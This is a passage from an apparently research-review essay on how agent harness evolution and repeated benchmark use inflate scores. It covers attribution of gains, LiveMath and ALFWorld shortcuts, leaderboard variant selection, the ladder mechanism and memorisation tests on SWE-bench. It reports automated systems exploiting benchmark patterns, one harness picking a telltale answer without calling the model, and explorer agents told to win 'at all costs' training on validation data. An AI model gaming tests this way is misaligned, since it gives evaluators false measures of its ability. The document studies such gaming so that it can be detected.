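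Wang and colleagues did find large gains in long games, where they let the agent rewrite its harness separately for each game. On the public games of ARC-AGI-3, in which an agent has to discover the rules by playing, the average score rose from 43.3 to 77.5 for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 21.1 to 38.2 for GPT-5.6 Terra. The agents wrote themselves useful tools, such as one that compares successive frames. Each harness had to help with only one game, so these results don't show whether it would help with another.

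### Dividing a gain into its causes

Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, tried to determine where a gain comes from. They compare the initial harness H₀ and the evolved harness Ĥ with two further versions. One is H₀ with as much computation as Ĥ uses, for example through extra attempts. The other is Ĥ after an analysis agent has switched off any shortcuts it found, with a person reviewing the decision. If S is the score on the search set, the three parts of the gain are

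- extra computation: T = S(H₀ with equal computation) − S(H₀)
- overfitting: O = S(Ĥ) − S(Ĥ without shortcuts)
- remainder: G = S(Ĥ without shortcuts) − S(H₀ with equal computation).

The parts add up to the whole gain, S(Ĥ) − S(H₀). For example, evolving the harness let a small model, Qwen3-4B, solve 13 more of 48 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The evolved harness showed a warning whenever the model's fix added 12 or more lines, because successful fixes in the search set had been short. With this warning off, the model solved three fewer tasks. The evolved harness also made 44% more model calls, and the original harness solved three more tasks when given extra attempts. The remaining seven tasks in the gain came from changes such as a message shown when the model's edit has not altered any file.

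Ding and colleagues applied the method to 25 combinations of model, benchmark and evolution system, and found statistically significant gains in 21. On average, overfitting accounted for 54% of the gain and extra computation for 14%. A breakdown of the published results shows that these shares vary widely between benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Significant gains | Overfitting | Extra computation | Remainder |
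|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | 6 | 89% | 0% | 11% |
| LiveMath (multiple-choice mathematics) | 7 | 83% | 7% | 10% |
| CREATE (finding varied creative answers) | 3 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 5 | 5% | 6% | 90% |
| All | 21 | 54% | 14% | 32% |

ALFWorld and LiveMath account for 13 of the 21 cases and almost all of the overfitting. The overall figure of 54% would be much lower with different benchmarks, so it is weak evidence of how much harness evolution overfits in general.

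LiveMath shows how a held-out set can share the flaw that produced a gain. In 21 of its 35 search questions, one option states that another option is correct but that a stronger result can be proven. The option that says this is right all 21 times. All three evolution systems found the pattern, and one wrote code that selects the option without calling the model. The same option appears in 53 of the 124 test questions and is always right. With the evolved harness, the smallest model answered all 53 correctly but only 22 of the other 71. Much of its test score therefore comes from recognising the option's wording rather than from better mathematics.

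The ALFWorld result is harder to judge. For the smallest model, the proposer wrote a 503-line program that encodes where objects are usually kept and which appliance heats or cools them, and that never calls the model. It completed every search task and 93.3% of the held-out tasks, even though Ding and colleagues had kept several types of task out of the search set. They still count the whole gain as overfitting because the program depends on ALFWorld's fixed phrases and rules.

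Under the definition used so far, that verdict depends on the intended kind of task. If the program only has to play ALFWorld, it hasn't overfitted, since nearly all of its gain holds on new games. But it would be useless to a household robot that receives instructions in ordinary language. The gain also doesn't measure the small model's ability, because the proposer, Claude Opus 4.8, supplied the knowledge.

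The remaining gain isn't proof of a general improvement either, since the audit may have missed some shortcuts. For two models on SWE-bench Verified, Ding and colleagues attributed none of the gain to shortcuts, yet both models did worse on held-out tasks than with the original harness.

A common safeguard is to choose the harness that scores best on a separate validation set. This raised average held-out scores by 8.0 points on ALFWorld and 8.5 on SWE-bench Verified, but by only 0.8 on LiveMath, whose validation questions contain the same telltale option. Across 16 combinations of model and benchmark, it helped in ten and hurt in six.

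### Evolved harnesses that did better on new tasks

*Harness Compass* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) evolved a harness for GPT-5.4 on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and tested it on the other 450. Its system, HarnessCompass, forbids edits that mention a particular task, test or private function. The proposer has to check every edit against the question "Would this still help a task from a library I have never seen?" This rule would reject the prompt line about `statements.py` and allow the notice about incomplete search lists.

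The system has two further parts. The first asks the agent where the harness hindered it and keeps only the answers that the trajectory supports. The second edits the instructions and the executable code separately, then merges the changes that work. Zhang and colleagues added these parts one at a time and compared the results with AHE, which started from the same harness.

| Harness | 50 tasks used for evolution | 450 held-out tasks |
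|---|---|---|
| Initial | 54.0% | 51.6% |
| AHE | 63.0% | 54.7% |
| HarnessCompass, rule against specific edits only | 62.0% | 58.4% |
| The same, with the agent's feedback | 66.0% | 55.8% |
| The same, with separate editing and merging | 66.0% | 60.4% |

AHE gained 9.0 points on the tasks it used and 3.1 on new ones. The full HarnessCompass gained 12.0 points on the tasks it used and 8.8 on new ones, or about 40 extra tasks out of 450. The fourth row shows clear overfitting, because adding the agent's feedback raised the score on the tasks used by four points while the held-out score fell by 2.6. The evolved harness also raised the held-out score of a different model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 70.2% to 73.6%.

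Zhang and colleagues chose the 50 tasks at random from a benchmark of 500 tasks that covers only twelve software projects, and 231 of the tasks come from Django. The 450 held-out tasks therefore come largely from the same projects, so the experiment doesn't test whether the gain holds on an unseen library, which is the rule's standard.

*Bad Genius* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports less success with its own implementation of the method on OfficeQA, a set of questions about US Treasury documents. On 76 held-out questions, the initial harness scored 68.0%, HarnessCompass 64.0% and Meta-Harness 63.6%. Each score is uncertain by about nine points either way, so these results don't show that the methods did harm, but they give no sign of a benefit.

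In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, Xu (2026) evolved one harness on five benchmarks at once, covering command-line work, software repair, a simulated personal assistant, document questions and banking customer service. Each model started with a 49-line program and edited its own harness. In each round it worked on 60 tasks, 12 from each benchmark, and no task was repeated in a later round. After five rounds, Xu tested the harnesses on held-out tasks from the same benchmarks.

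| Model | Initial harness | Evolved harness | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 53.8% | 59.0% | +5.3 (1.4 to 9.1) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, three evolution runs | 55.7% | 60.6% | +5.0 (1.5 to 8.6) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 53.2% | 55.1% | +1.9 (−2.0 to 6.0) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.5% | 37.2% | −9.2 (−13.8 to −4.8) |

Luna's loss began with a wrong diagnosis. In the first round, Luna added code that deletes old messages when a conversation grows too long. This code also deleted users' requests, so the agent kept searching for information it had already received. Luna treated the longer runs as useless repetition and cut the retained history further, from 480,000 characters to 48,000. The agent's runs timed out more and more often.

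Xu also tried Sol's harness on five benchmarks that were not used to evolve it. The average score rose by 12.5 points, mostly because of BrowseComp-Plus, a set of research questions to be answered from a large collection of documents, where the score rose from 34% to 90%. The initial harness passed the full output of every command to the model, so one broad search could exceed the model's input limit and end the run. The evolved harness shortened long outputs. On the other four benchmarks, the average gain was 1.6 points, which could be due to chance.

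Preventing crashes is a real improvement because it helps any agent, but engineers worked out how to do it long ago. The harnesses evolved by Sol and GLM-5.3 did about as well as Codex and Claude Code, the professional products for those models. Xu's results therefore show that a strong model can rebuild the essentials of a good harness from very little, but not that it can keep improving once the essentials are in place.

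Improving an agent further in one area can also undo earlier gains. When Sol evolved its harness for two more rounds, mainly on a new benchmark, its average on the original five fell by 2.7 points. Xu had mixed in some old tasks to prevent this, but they happened not to include the type of task that one new rule made impossible.

### Why the results disagree

The experiments tested different claims, as their designs show.

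| Experiment | Tasks used for evolution | Held-out tasks | Held-out gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AHE, by Wang and colleagues | 45, plus 10 for validation | 34, same benchmark | None on average |
| AHE, by Zhang and colleagues | 50 | 450, same benchmark | 3.1 points |
| HarnessCompass, by Zhang and colleagues | 50 | 450, same benchmark | 8.8 points |
| Five benchmarks at once, by Xu | 300 | 29 to 100 per benchmark | −9.2 to 5.3 points, depending on the model |
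| Meta-Harness for classification, by Lee and colleagues | Three datasets | Nine new datasets | 2.9 points over the best alternative |

The size of the test explains part of the disagreement. A gain of three points is 14 tasks out of 450 but only one task out of 34. Wang and colleagues, who tested on 34 tasks, could not have distinguished a gain that small from chance, so their result is compatible with the small gain that Zhang and colleagues measured for AHE.

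The size of the gain may also depend on the starting harness, since one that crashes on long output leaves room for a large and general repair. On 29 held-out tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, Xu found that Sol rose from 66.7% to 84.7% and GLM-5.3 from 50.6% to 63.2%, while Wang and colleagues found a flat average on the same benchmark. Both experiments began with little more than a command line, so a shortage of tools can't explain the difference. But Xu's starting harness had no limit on output, no time limit for commands and no way to recover from errors. If Wang and colleagues' harness already handled some of these problems, it had less to gain. The models and evolution methods also differed, so this explanation remains a guess.

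The methods also differ in how strongly they select for performance on a particular set of tasks. Meta-Harness, as Ding and colleagues ran it, tests many candidates on the same search set and keeps the highest scorer, which rewards any trick that works on that set. Xu used new tasks in each round, so a trick for one batch was of little use in the next. But Xu also accepted every harness that could run, whatever its score, so Luna's harmful edits were not filtered out. Xu limited the number of lines a model could add, lowering the limit from 500 in the first round to 100 in the last, because early trials without a limit had accumulated rules for individual tasks.

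The best direct evidence is for restricting the edits, because Zhang and colleagues tested their rule separately. With the rule alone, HarnessCompass gained one point less than AHE on the tasks used for evolution but 3.7 points more on held-out tasks. No experiment varied the test size, the starting harness and the selection method one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown.

### How different the held-out tasks should be

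Kapoor and colleagues criticised agent benchmarks in 2024 for lacking suitable held-out sets, and set out levels of generality at which an agent can be tested. The experiments in this section cover several of these levels.

| What the developers hold out | Example | What a lasting gain supports |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks from the same benchmark | 450 tasks from SWE-bench Verified | The agent is better at more tasks like these |
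| Types of task in the same domain | ALFWorld tasks that require cooling an object | The agent is better within this domain |
| Whole benchmarks | BrowseComp-Plus for a harness evolved on other work | The agent is better at a wider range of work |

Developers can also test a harness on a model that wasn't used to evolve it, as Zhang and colleagues did with Sonnet 4.6. This shows whether the harness suits only the original model's quirks, but developers still need to test it on new tasks. A harness that always picks LiveMath's telltale option would raise every model's score on that benchmark, so changing the model wouldn't reveal the overfitting.

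Even a different type of task may share the benchmark's patterns, as the ALFWorld program shows. Zhu and colleagues call a rule that exploits such a pattern a benchmark-wide shortcut. In OfficeQA's documents, for instance, a statement such as "in thousands of dollars" appears directly before a table in 95.2% of cases. A harness could include an instruction to always look for units there. The rule would work on held-out questions but fail on documents that put the units elsewhere. An instruction to keep track of units is not such a shortcut, because answering the questions correctly requires tracking units in any format.

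Their test keeps the tasks and changes their presentation. A second agent, the Challenger, proposes a change to such things as the arrangement of search results. Programs check that the questions, answers, evidence and scoring stay the same. Zhu and colleagues then run both the initial harness H₀ and the evolved harness H on the original benchmark and on this counterfactual variant. The lost gain is

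Δ = [S(H) − S(H₀)] on the original − [S(H) − S(H₀)] on the variant.

Subtracting the initial harness's score each time adjusts for difficulty, in case the new format is harder for every agent. For example, if an evolved harness falls from 70% to 60% while the initial harness falls from 60% to 50%, the gain is still ten points and Δ is zero. If the initial harness stays at 60% instead, the whole gain has disappeared.

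When the Challenger in CHASE, a system that evolves agent harnesses, finds a variant that removes much of a harness's gain, CHASE confirms the effect on fresh tasks and then requires later harnesses to keep their gains on that variant as well. In the first round on OfficeQA, the new harness scored 8.2 points higher than the initial one on the original format but 5.1 points lower when the search results presented the tables differently, so CHASE rejected it.

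The clearest evidence comes from 208 artificial accounting tasks. Zhu and colleagues planted the shortcuts in these tasks themselves, so they could remove all of them. CHASE gained 5.3 points with the shortcuts in place and 23.1 without them, while a competing system, HarnessEvolve, gained 11.7 and 3.0. Removing the shortcuts cut the initial harness's score from 82% to 15%, so these tasks probably depended on shortcuts far more than an ordinary benchmark does.

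The evidence from real benchmarks is thin. Zhu and colleagues ran 21 held-out tasks from SWE-Bench Pro V2 five times each, for 105 runs. HarnessEvolve succeeded in nine more runs than the initial harness on the original format, but in four more after the layout of the bug reports and tool output changed. CHASE's lead fell from twelve runs to eleven. On OfficeQA's 76 final questions, HarnessEvolve's gain rose from 1.3 points to 2.6 because the new format hurt the initial harness more.

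Developers also have to decide whether to reject a rule that fails on a counterfactual variant, and this depends on which documents the agent will read. Rejecting a rule to look for units above the table would make an agent worse at its job if it will only read Treasury documents in their present format. But the rule is a fault if customers will supply reports from many sources, and a held-out set of Treasury questions would not reveal it.

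## The statistics of using the same test many times

A useless edit can raise an agent's score by chance, and the more versions the developers test, the more chance is likely to inflate the best score.

### The best of ten equal harnesses

Suppose developers try ten edits to a harness, and none makes any difference. The benchmark has 89 tasks. The agent always passes 40 of them, always fails 31 and has a 50% chance of passing each of the other 18. Each of the ten edited harnesses will pass 49 tasks on average, or 55%. The number of passes among the 18 uncertain tasks has a standard deviation of √(18 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 2.1 tasks, so the score has a standard deviation of about 2.4 percentage points.

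The developers run each harness once and keep the one with the highest score. The largest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The chosen harness will therefore score about 58.7% on average, an apparent gain of 3.7 points from edits that do nothing. The normal distribution is an approximation, and an exact calculation for 18 coin flips gives 3.6 points. With 60 harnesses, the number in a typical Meta-Harness run, the same approximation gives a false gain of 5.5 points.

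This calculation assumes that the runs are independent. If the same chance factor affects all ten runs, such as a slow server that day, the scores will differ less and the false gain will be smaller. The result also depends on how many tasks are uncertain. An agent with a 55% chance of passing each task would have the same average score, but the standard deviation would be 5.3 points and the best of ten would appear to gain 8.1 points.

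If the developers run each harness five times and compare the averages, the standard deviation falls to 1.1 points and the false gain to 1.6. Rerunning only the winner and reporting the new score alone takes fewer runs, and that score will be 55% on average. Averaging the old and new scores would keep half of the false gain.

However, rerunning the same tasks removes only random variation between runs. It would not remove the gain from the library agent's prompt line about `statements.py`, which would raise the score every time.

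### Private variants on a public leaderboard

The same kind of selection can distort a public leaderboard. On Chatbot Arena, people enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each model's strength from its wins and losses, adjusting for its opponents' strength. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies had tested several private variants of a model and published only the score of the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4, or 43 including those on the site's separate vision leaderboard.

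Part of the resulting gain is real, because the variants may differ in quality and users benefit if the company releases the best one. Singh and colleagues entered the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names to isolate the effect of luck. The two entries scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Two different variants of a larger Aya model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. Several members of the team work for Cohere, which makes the Aya models and competes on the leaderboard.

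The operator, now called Arena, replied that the difference between the two identical entries' scores is ordinary noise because their confidence intervals overlap. This is correct but doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that can publish the higher of two noisy scores benefits from the noise.

The size of the benefit is less clear. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives conflicting figures for its simulation, a rise of about 100 points with 10 variants and about 50 with 20. Arena objects that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores, and estimates the effect at 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. The identical entries allow a rough check. Their margins of about 21 points either way imply a standard deviation of about 11, if these are 95% intervals. The best of 27 equally good variants would then score about 21 points too high. That is compatible with Arena's lower estimate,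 since the false gain shrinks as votes accumulate, and both are far below 100.

Votes cast after a model's release dilute any gain that came from luck. If the old votes stay in the calculation, a false gain of 11 points from 3,000 votes falls to about 5.5 after 3,000 more. Arena promised in its reply to mark a model's score as "provisional" until it had 2,000 fresh votes if the company had tested more than ten models in parallel. Under Arena's rules of April 2026, the score of any model that was anonymous before its release is preliminary until "enough" fresh votes arrive. Companies can still test several variants and keep the scores of the unreleased ones private. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and to limit the number of variants tested at a time, for example to three.

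New votes would not correct for developers fitting a model to the tastes of Arena's users. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0% to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena points out that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts with an LLM judge, so the result doesn't measure the gain on the live leaderboard.

### When each attempt builds on earlier scores

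The ten harnesses in the example did not depend on each other's results. Developers normally use each score to decide what to try next. This is called adaptive overfitting, and it can produce much larger false gains.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, demonstrate it with an attack on a prediction competition. Competitors have to predict 12,000 yes-or-no labels, and the public leaderboard uses 4,000 of them. The attacker knows nothing about the labels and proceeds as follows:

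1. Submit many lists of random answers.
2. Keep the lists that score better than 50%.
3. For each question, submit the answer that most of these lists give.

Each list that the attacker keeps agrees with the public labels slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote combines these small advantages. By a normal approximation, the vote from 400 random lists would score about 57% on the public labels, while the best single list would score about 52%. The final list still scores about 50% on the 8,000 labels that the leaderboard doesn't use. With k submissions and n labels, the false gain from this attack grows as √(k/n), whereas the false gain from choosing the best of k fixed candidates grows only as √((ln k)/n).

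A milder case occurred in a 2014 Kaggle competition on Higgs boson data. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a team that adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. The team ranked first on the public leaderboard but eighth in the final ranking, which used other data.

### Reused tests that remained informative

This does not seem to be typical. Two studies from 2019 suggest that benchmarks researchers have used for years still have some use.

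In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Researchers had used these two collections of labelled images heavily for almost a decade. On the new test sets, accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points for CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 for ImageNet.

"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" divides the drop in accuracy between an old test and a new one into three parts: the effect of reusing the old test, a difference in difficulty between the old and new images, and chance. Chance can explain only about one point with 10,000 new images. The paper compares many models to separate the other two parts. Newer models tended to lose less than older ones, whereas they should have lost more if reuse had inflated the scores, since researchers had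 tuned them to the old test for longer. On ImageNet, the early network AlexNet fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, and the later ResNet-152 fell from 78.3% to 67.0%, so the later model's advantage grew from 21.8 points to 23.0. On CIFAR-10, each extra point on the old test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one.

Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were slightly harder. They could almost restore the original ImageNet scores by selecting only the easiest images from their pool. This evidence is indirect, because nobody could draw new images from exactly the original source, but overfitting can't easily explain the growing advantage of newer models.

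*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) examined more than a hundred Kaggle competitions, each with a public ranking that participants could consult throughout and a final ranking on data used only once. Comparing the two rankings showed little evidence of substantial overfitting, though there were exceptions, such as the Higgs team. *MLE-bench* (2024), which tests agents on past Kaggle competitions, compares the agents' scores with the private leaderboards because some submissions had overfitted the public ones.

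### Why a short description limits overfitting

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, test the possible explanation that successful methods in machine learning are easy to describe. A researcher may look at hundreds of scores, but the final method may consist of a familiar type of network, a standard training algorithm and a few settings. There are relatively few short descriptions, so it is unlikely that any of them matches the quirks of a large test set by chance.

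A mathematical bound makes this precise. With probability at least 1 − δ, every method that a description in M can produce satisfies

|test score − true score| ≤ √( ln(2|M|/δ) / (2n) ).

- n is the number of examples in the test set, which must be independent random draws from the intended kind of data.
- M is the set of all allowed descriptions, which the researchers must fix before they look at the test, and |M| is the number of descriptions in it.
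- δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails.
- ln is the natural logarithm.
- The true score is the average over all data of the intended kind. Scores run from 0 to 1.

For one method chosen in advance, the probability of a gap larger than ε is at most 2·exp(−2nε²), by Hoeffding's inequality. The probability of such a gap for at least one of |M| methods is at most |M| times this value, or 2|M|·exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives the bound. The bound holds however the researchers arrived at their description, because it covers every description they could have chosen.

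If a description has at most 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, Bertran and colleagues count at most 100,000³³ possible descriptions, where the exponent is 33 to allow for shorter ones. ln|M| is then about 380. With δ = 0.05, the bound is about 6 points for n = 50,000. For n = 45 it is 206 points, which is uninformative because two scores can't differ by more than 100.

The bound is pessimistic because it counts every string of tokens, including nonsense. Bertran and colleagues therefore treat the number of tokens as a rough measure of how much a description could contain.

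### The ladder mechanism

Organisers can also limit what competitors learn from the test. Blum and Hardt propose a leaderboard called the Ladder, which reveals a new, rounded score only if the submission beats the competitor's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. The attacker with random lists learns little, because after a few lucky lists almost none of the others beat the previous best. The guaranteed limit on the error grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions, rather than with its square root.

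Bertran and colleagues use a stricter version that returns only one bit, indicating whether the new model beat the best one so far. Suppose a researcher can make up to 50 submissions and stops after seven improvements. The first submission always counts as an improvement, so the other six can fall at any of the remaining 49 positions. This gives about 14 million possible histories up to the seventh improvement. These histories serve as the descriptions in M, and there are far fewer of them than possible 32-token prompts.

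The table applies the bound to different test sizes, with δ = 0.05. For the ladder, δ is divided equally among the seven improvements.

| Examples or tasks in the test | One method, chosen in advance | Seventh improvement on the ladder | Any 32-token description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 20 points | 50 points | over 100 points |
| 89 | 14 points | 35 points | over 100 points |
| 500 | 6 points | 15 points | 62 points |
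| 5,000 | 2 points | 5 points | 20 points |
| 50,000 | 0.6 points | 1.5 points | 6 points |

*Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports that the original Ladder has a weakness that leads to severe overfitting when the test is small. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of examples needed for the Ladder's guarantee grows in proportion to the number of accounts a competitor uses.

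The Ladder may also help explain why reused tests held up. Blum and Hardt observe that researchers are in effect following the Ladder's rule when they use a test only to check whether a new method clearly beats their previous best.

### Reproducing a strategy from a few words

Bertran and colleagues used AI agents to test whether good methods really fit into short descriptions. A human researcher can't forget what earlier scores suggested, but a fresh agent knows only what its prompt contains, beyond what the model learned in training. They used three agents, all running Claude Opus in Claude Code:

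1. The explorer repeatedly edits a training program, trains a model and receives its score on a validation set. It can't see the validation examples.
2. The compressor reads the record of this search and describes the best method in at most 64 or 32 tokens.
3. The reproducer receives the description and the training data and builds the model again. It has no access to the validation set or the explorer's code.

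The eight datasets covered census incomes, artificial gene data, film-review sentiment, two image-classification tasks (CIFAR-10 and ImageNet), image generation, language modelling and human preferences between chatbot answers. The validation sets had between 5,000 and 50,000 examples, except the language-modelling set, which had five million tokens.

The explorers produced 41 successive best models. With 32-token descriptions, the reproducers came within 5% of the explorer's validation score, or beat it, in 38 cases. The result with 64 tokens was the same. For one language model examined more closely, performance held up with a 16-token description but fell sharply at 8 tokens, when details such as the batch size no longer fit.

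The 5% margin is generous on some datasets. In the ladder experiment described below, the explorer reached 94% on film reviews and 82% on census incomes, so scores of 90% and 78% would have counted as matches. Reproducers with no description reached 91% and 79% on data the explorer had not seen, so success on these two datasets is weak evidence about the descriptions. The gene data provide better evidence, since reproducers without a description averaged 62% and the explorer reached 75%.

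In a second experiment, the explorer received only the ladder's one-bit answers. On all eight datasets, its final models did at least as well on unseen data as those of explorers that saw full scores, so the precise scores had evidently contributed little to the search. For the five classification datasets, a tighter version of the bound gave margins of 0.6 to 2.5 points, and the actual differences between validation and unseen data were at most 1.9 points.

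The third experiment tested whether compression fails when a model has overfitted. Bertran and colleagues told explorers to maximise validation accuracy "at all costs" and gave them the validation examples themselves. For some datasets they also made the validation set smaller or added wrong labels. The explorers responded by training on the validation data. Of 102 successive best models, 38 scored more than 10% better on validation data than on unseen data. The compressor described all 102 methods in up to 128 tokens. Reproducers fell more than 5% short of the explorer's validation score for all 38 overfitted models and for 6 of the other 64. Using this shortfall as a test for overfitting gives a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 91%.

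However, these explorers overfitted blatantly, by training on the validation examples. A reproducer without those examples was almost bound to lose the advantage, so the experiment doesn't show that compression would detect an agent that had slowly adapted to a test through its scores. The 102 models also came from far fewer searches, so they are not 102 independent cases.

The guarantee is also limited to the reproducer's model, and a close match is only indirect evidence that the explorer's model hasn't overfitted. It further assumes that Claude hadn't learned the validation data during training. Bertran and colleagues think it unlikely that Claude had, because the explorers improved gradually and very short descriptions failed, but they recommend testing on data collected after Claude was trained.

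### Why agent benchmarks may be less robust

An agent benchmark often has tens of tasks, while the validation sets in these experiments had thousands of examples. As the table shows, even a harness that developers chose before seeing any results could score 14 points too high or too low on 89 tasks. The bound is a worst case that is too loose to rule out overfitting, which doesn't imply that overfitting has occurred, but the theory gives agent developers almost no guarantee against it.

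Harnesses can also be much longer than the descriptions in these experiments. The program an automated search produced for ALFWorld had 503 lines. At ten tokens a line, a description quoting the whole program would have about 5,000 tokens, and bringing the bound down to 6 points would require about eight million tasks. A shorter description might work just as well. For example, "Show a notice when the search list is incomplete" would be enough for another agent to rebuild the library harness's useful feature. But a long list of rules about particular objects and phrases may have no short equivalent.

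Agent developers also usually see much more than a score. They read the tasks and the trajectories, so their situation is closer to the third experiment, in which the explorers could open the validation examples, than to the first two. They need the trajectories for diagnosis, but they can keep a separate set of tasks whose trajectories nobody reads, and use the ladder on that set to learn only whether a new harness beats the old one.

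Bertran and colleagues mention an earlier explanation that image benchmarks are durable because competing models make similar predictions, so researchers are choosing among fewer different candidates than it seems. Agents pose a further problem because their results vary between runs, unlike those of a fixed image classifier, so developers can pick a lucky score even among identical harnesses.

Developers could adapt the compression test to harnesses. One agent would describe an evolved harness in a few dozen words, and another would build a harness from the original code and this description. If the gain disappeared, they would have reason to suspect that it depended on details of the test tasks, though they would need repeated runs to distinguish this from luck. A rule that exploits a pattern across the whole benchmark could still pass. For example, the trick that worked on LiveMath, "Choose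 the option that mentions a stronger result", fits easily into 32 tokens.

### Rankings and absolute scores

Even when scores are unreliable, the ranking of the agents may be more stable. On the new ImageNet test, every model lost at least ten points, but few moved far in the ranking because the losses were similar.

In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) found a similar pattern on eight agent benchmarks. Ndzomga tested how well an agent's results on part of a benchmark predict its result on all of it, including for agents in unfamiliar harnesses and agents that joined the leaderboard later. Spearman's ρ measured agreement between rankings and is 1 for identical orders, while R² measured the accuracy of predicted scores and is 1 for perfect predictions. With the best task-selection method for each benchmark, ρ stayed between 0.90 and 0.96 under all the conditions, but R²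 fell from 0.90 to as low as 0.54. Picking the best method for each benchmark raises these figures slightly. Averaged over all methods, ρ was 0.85 to 0.91 and R² was 0.46 to 0.74.

The most reliable method used only tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents had passed. Tasks that nearly all agents pass or fail do little to distinguish them. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, this left 39 of the 89 tasks, and the ranking of 101 agents on those 39 closely matched their ranking on the full set.

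Ndzomga's result doesn't show that rankings stay the same when developers repeatedly tune agents to the same test, because Ndzomga varied which tasks counted, not how often developers had used them. The smaller task sets were subsets of the full benchmarks, scored on the same runs, so a lucky pass could raise an agent's place in both rankings.

High overall agreement can also hide changes among close competitors. *MS MARCO* (2021) examined a leaderboard for search engines with 5,793 public queries and 45 private ones. In repeated random samples of the private queries, the leader on the public set came third or fourth on average, depending on the measure. Hill-climbing relies on similarly close comparisons, since each new harness usually differs only slightly from the last. In the 89-task example, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 3.4 points, so a three-point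 lead is weak evidence that one harness is better.

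## Models trained towards a benchmark

Developers can train the model itself as well as edit its harness. Training changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. A reviewer who finds the name `statements.py` in a prompt can delete it, but nobody can find that name by reading the weights. Researchers therefore have to infer from a model's behavior what it has learned.

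Training towards a benchmark can teach a model details of particular tasks, such as that the second copy of the library's fee calculation is in `statements.py`. It can teach the benchmark's format and patterns, such as how to submit a change and how long a typical repair is. It can also teach a skill that transfers, such as checking every symptom in a bug report. All three raise the benchmark score, but they should affect scores on other tests differently.

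| What the model learned | Same tasks, disguised | New tasks in the same format | Other kinds of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particular tasks | Gain shrinks | No gain | No gain |
| Format and habits | Gain stays | Gain | No gain, or a loss |
| A skill that transfers | Gain stays | Gain | Gain |

A real model has usually learned a mixture of things that raise its score, so the evidence tends to show how much each contributed to a gain rather than identify a single cause.

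### Testing what a model remembers

One test for memorisation withholds information a model should need and checks whether it still answers correctly. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave models a bug report and the name of the software project, but no code or list of files, and asked them to name a file that the official fix changed. The best result was 76% on SWE-bench Verified and 53% on projects outside SWE-bench, although these included NumPy, pandas and others that are probably just as common in training data.

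In another test, researchers deleted the functions that the official fix changes and asked the model to write them without a description of what each should do. They then measured the share of five-token sequences in the model's code that also appeared in the real code. This overlap reached 35% on SWE-bench and 18% on other benchmarks.

A model can reach 53% by guessing, because bug reports often mention a class or function and programmers tend to name files after what they contain. Only the extra 23 points suggest memory, and some of those may reflect projects with fewer files or more predictable names. The test also can't distinguish a model that remembers the bug from one that knows the project well.

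In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for more specific memories of SWE-bench Verified. They split each bug report in the benchmark into pieces and showed them to the model one at a time, from general to specific, along with the task's identification number. After each piece, human experts checked whether the model had produced details of the task that were not in the prompt. Every model did so on more than 65% of the tasks. That figure includes cases where the model only named the right file, which it might have guessed. On more than 18% of the tasks, the model recalled parts of the fix or its tests, which are much harder to guess.

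### Fresh tasks and disguised ones

Researchers can also compare a model's results on old tasks with its results on tasks newer than the model. *SWE-rebench* (2025) describes an automatic system that collects such tasks, partly because SWE-bench has been public since late 2023. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5.4 mini solved 46.8% of SWE-bench Verified but only 17.3% of 110 new tasks from SWE-rebench. Memorisation may explain part of that gap, but we can't tell how much because the new tasks may also be harder.

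Altering the old tasks avoids this problem if they stay equally difficult. *Saving SWE-Bench* (2025) turns formal bug reports into the kind of request that programmers type into a chat assistant, and argues that testing with the original reports overestimates how well agents fix bugs in practice. A lower score on these requests would not necessarily indicate memorisation, because a casual request may lack details that the report contained.

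Chen and colleagues tried to keep all the information and change only what looks familiar. They made four alterations:

- **Wording:** a language model rewrites the bug report, and another checks that nothing important is missing.
- **Names:** the project's own files, classes and functions get new names, so Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. A translator converts the agent's commands back to the real names before they run.
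- **Order:** functions appear in a different order within the files that the official fix changes.
- **Code:** the code around the bug is written differently but behaves the same, bug included.

For the last two alterations, they ran the project's tests to confirm that the bug was still there and everything else still worked. They made three versions of each altered task and averaged the results.

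| Alteration | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.6% | 46.8% | 72.8% |
| Wording | 44.6% | 46.8% | 70.8% |
| Names | 37.2% | 40.4% | 66.8% |
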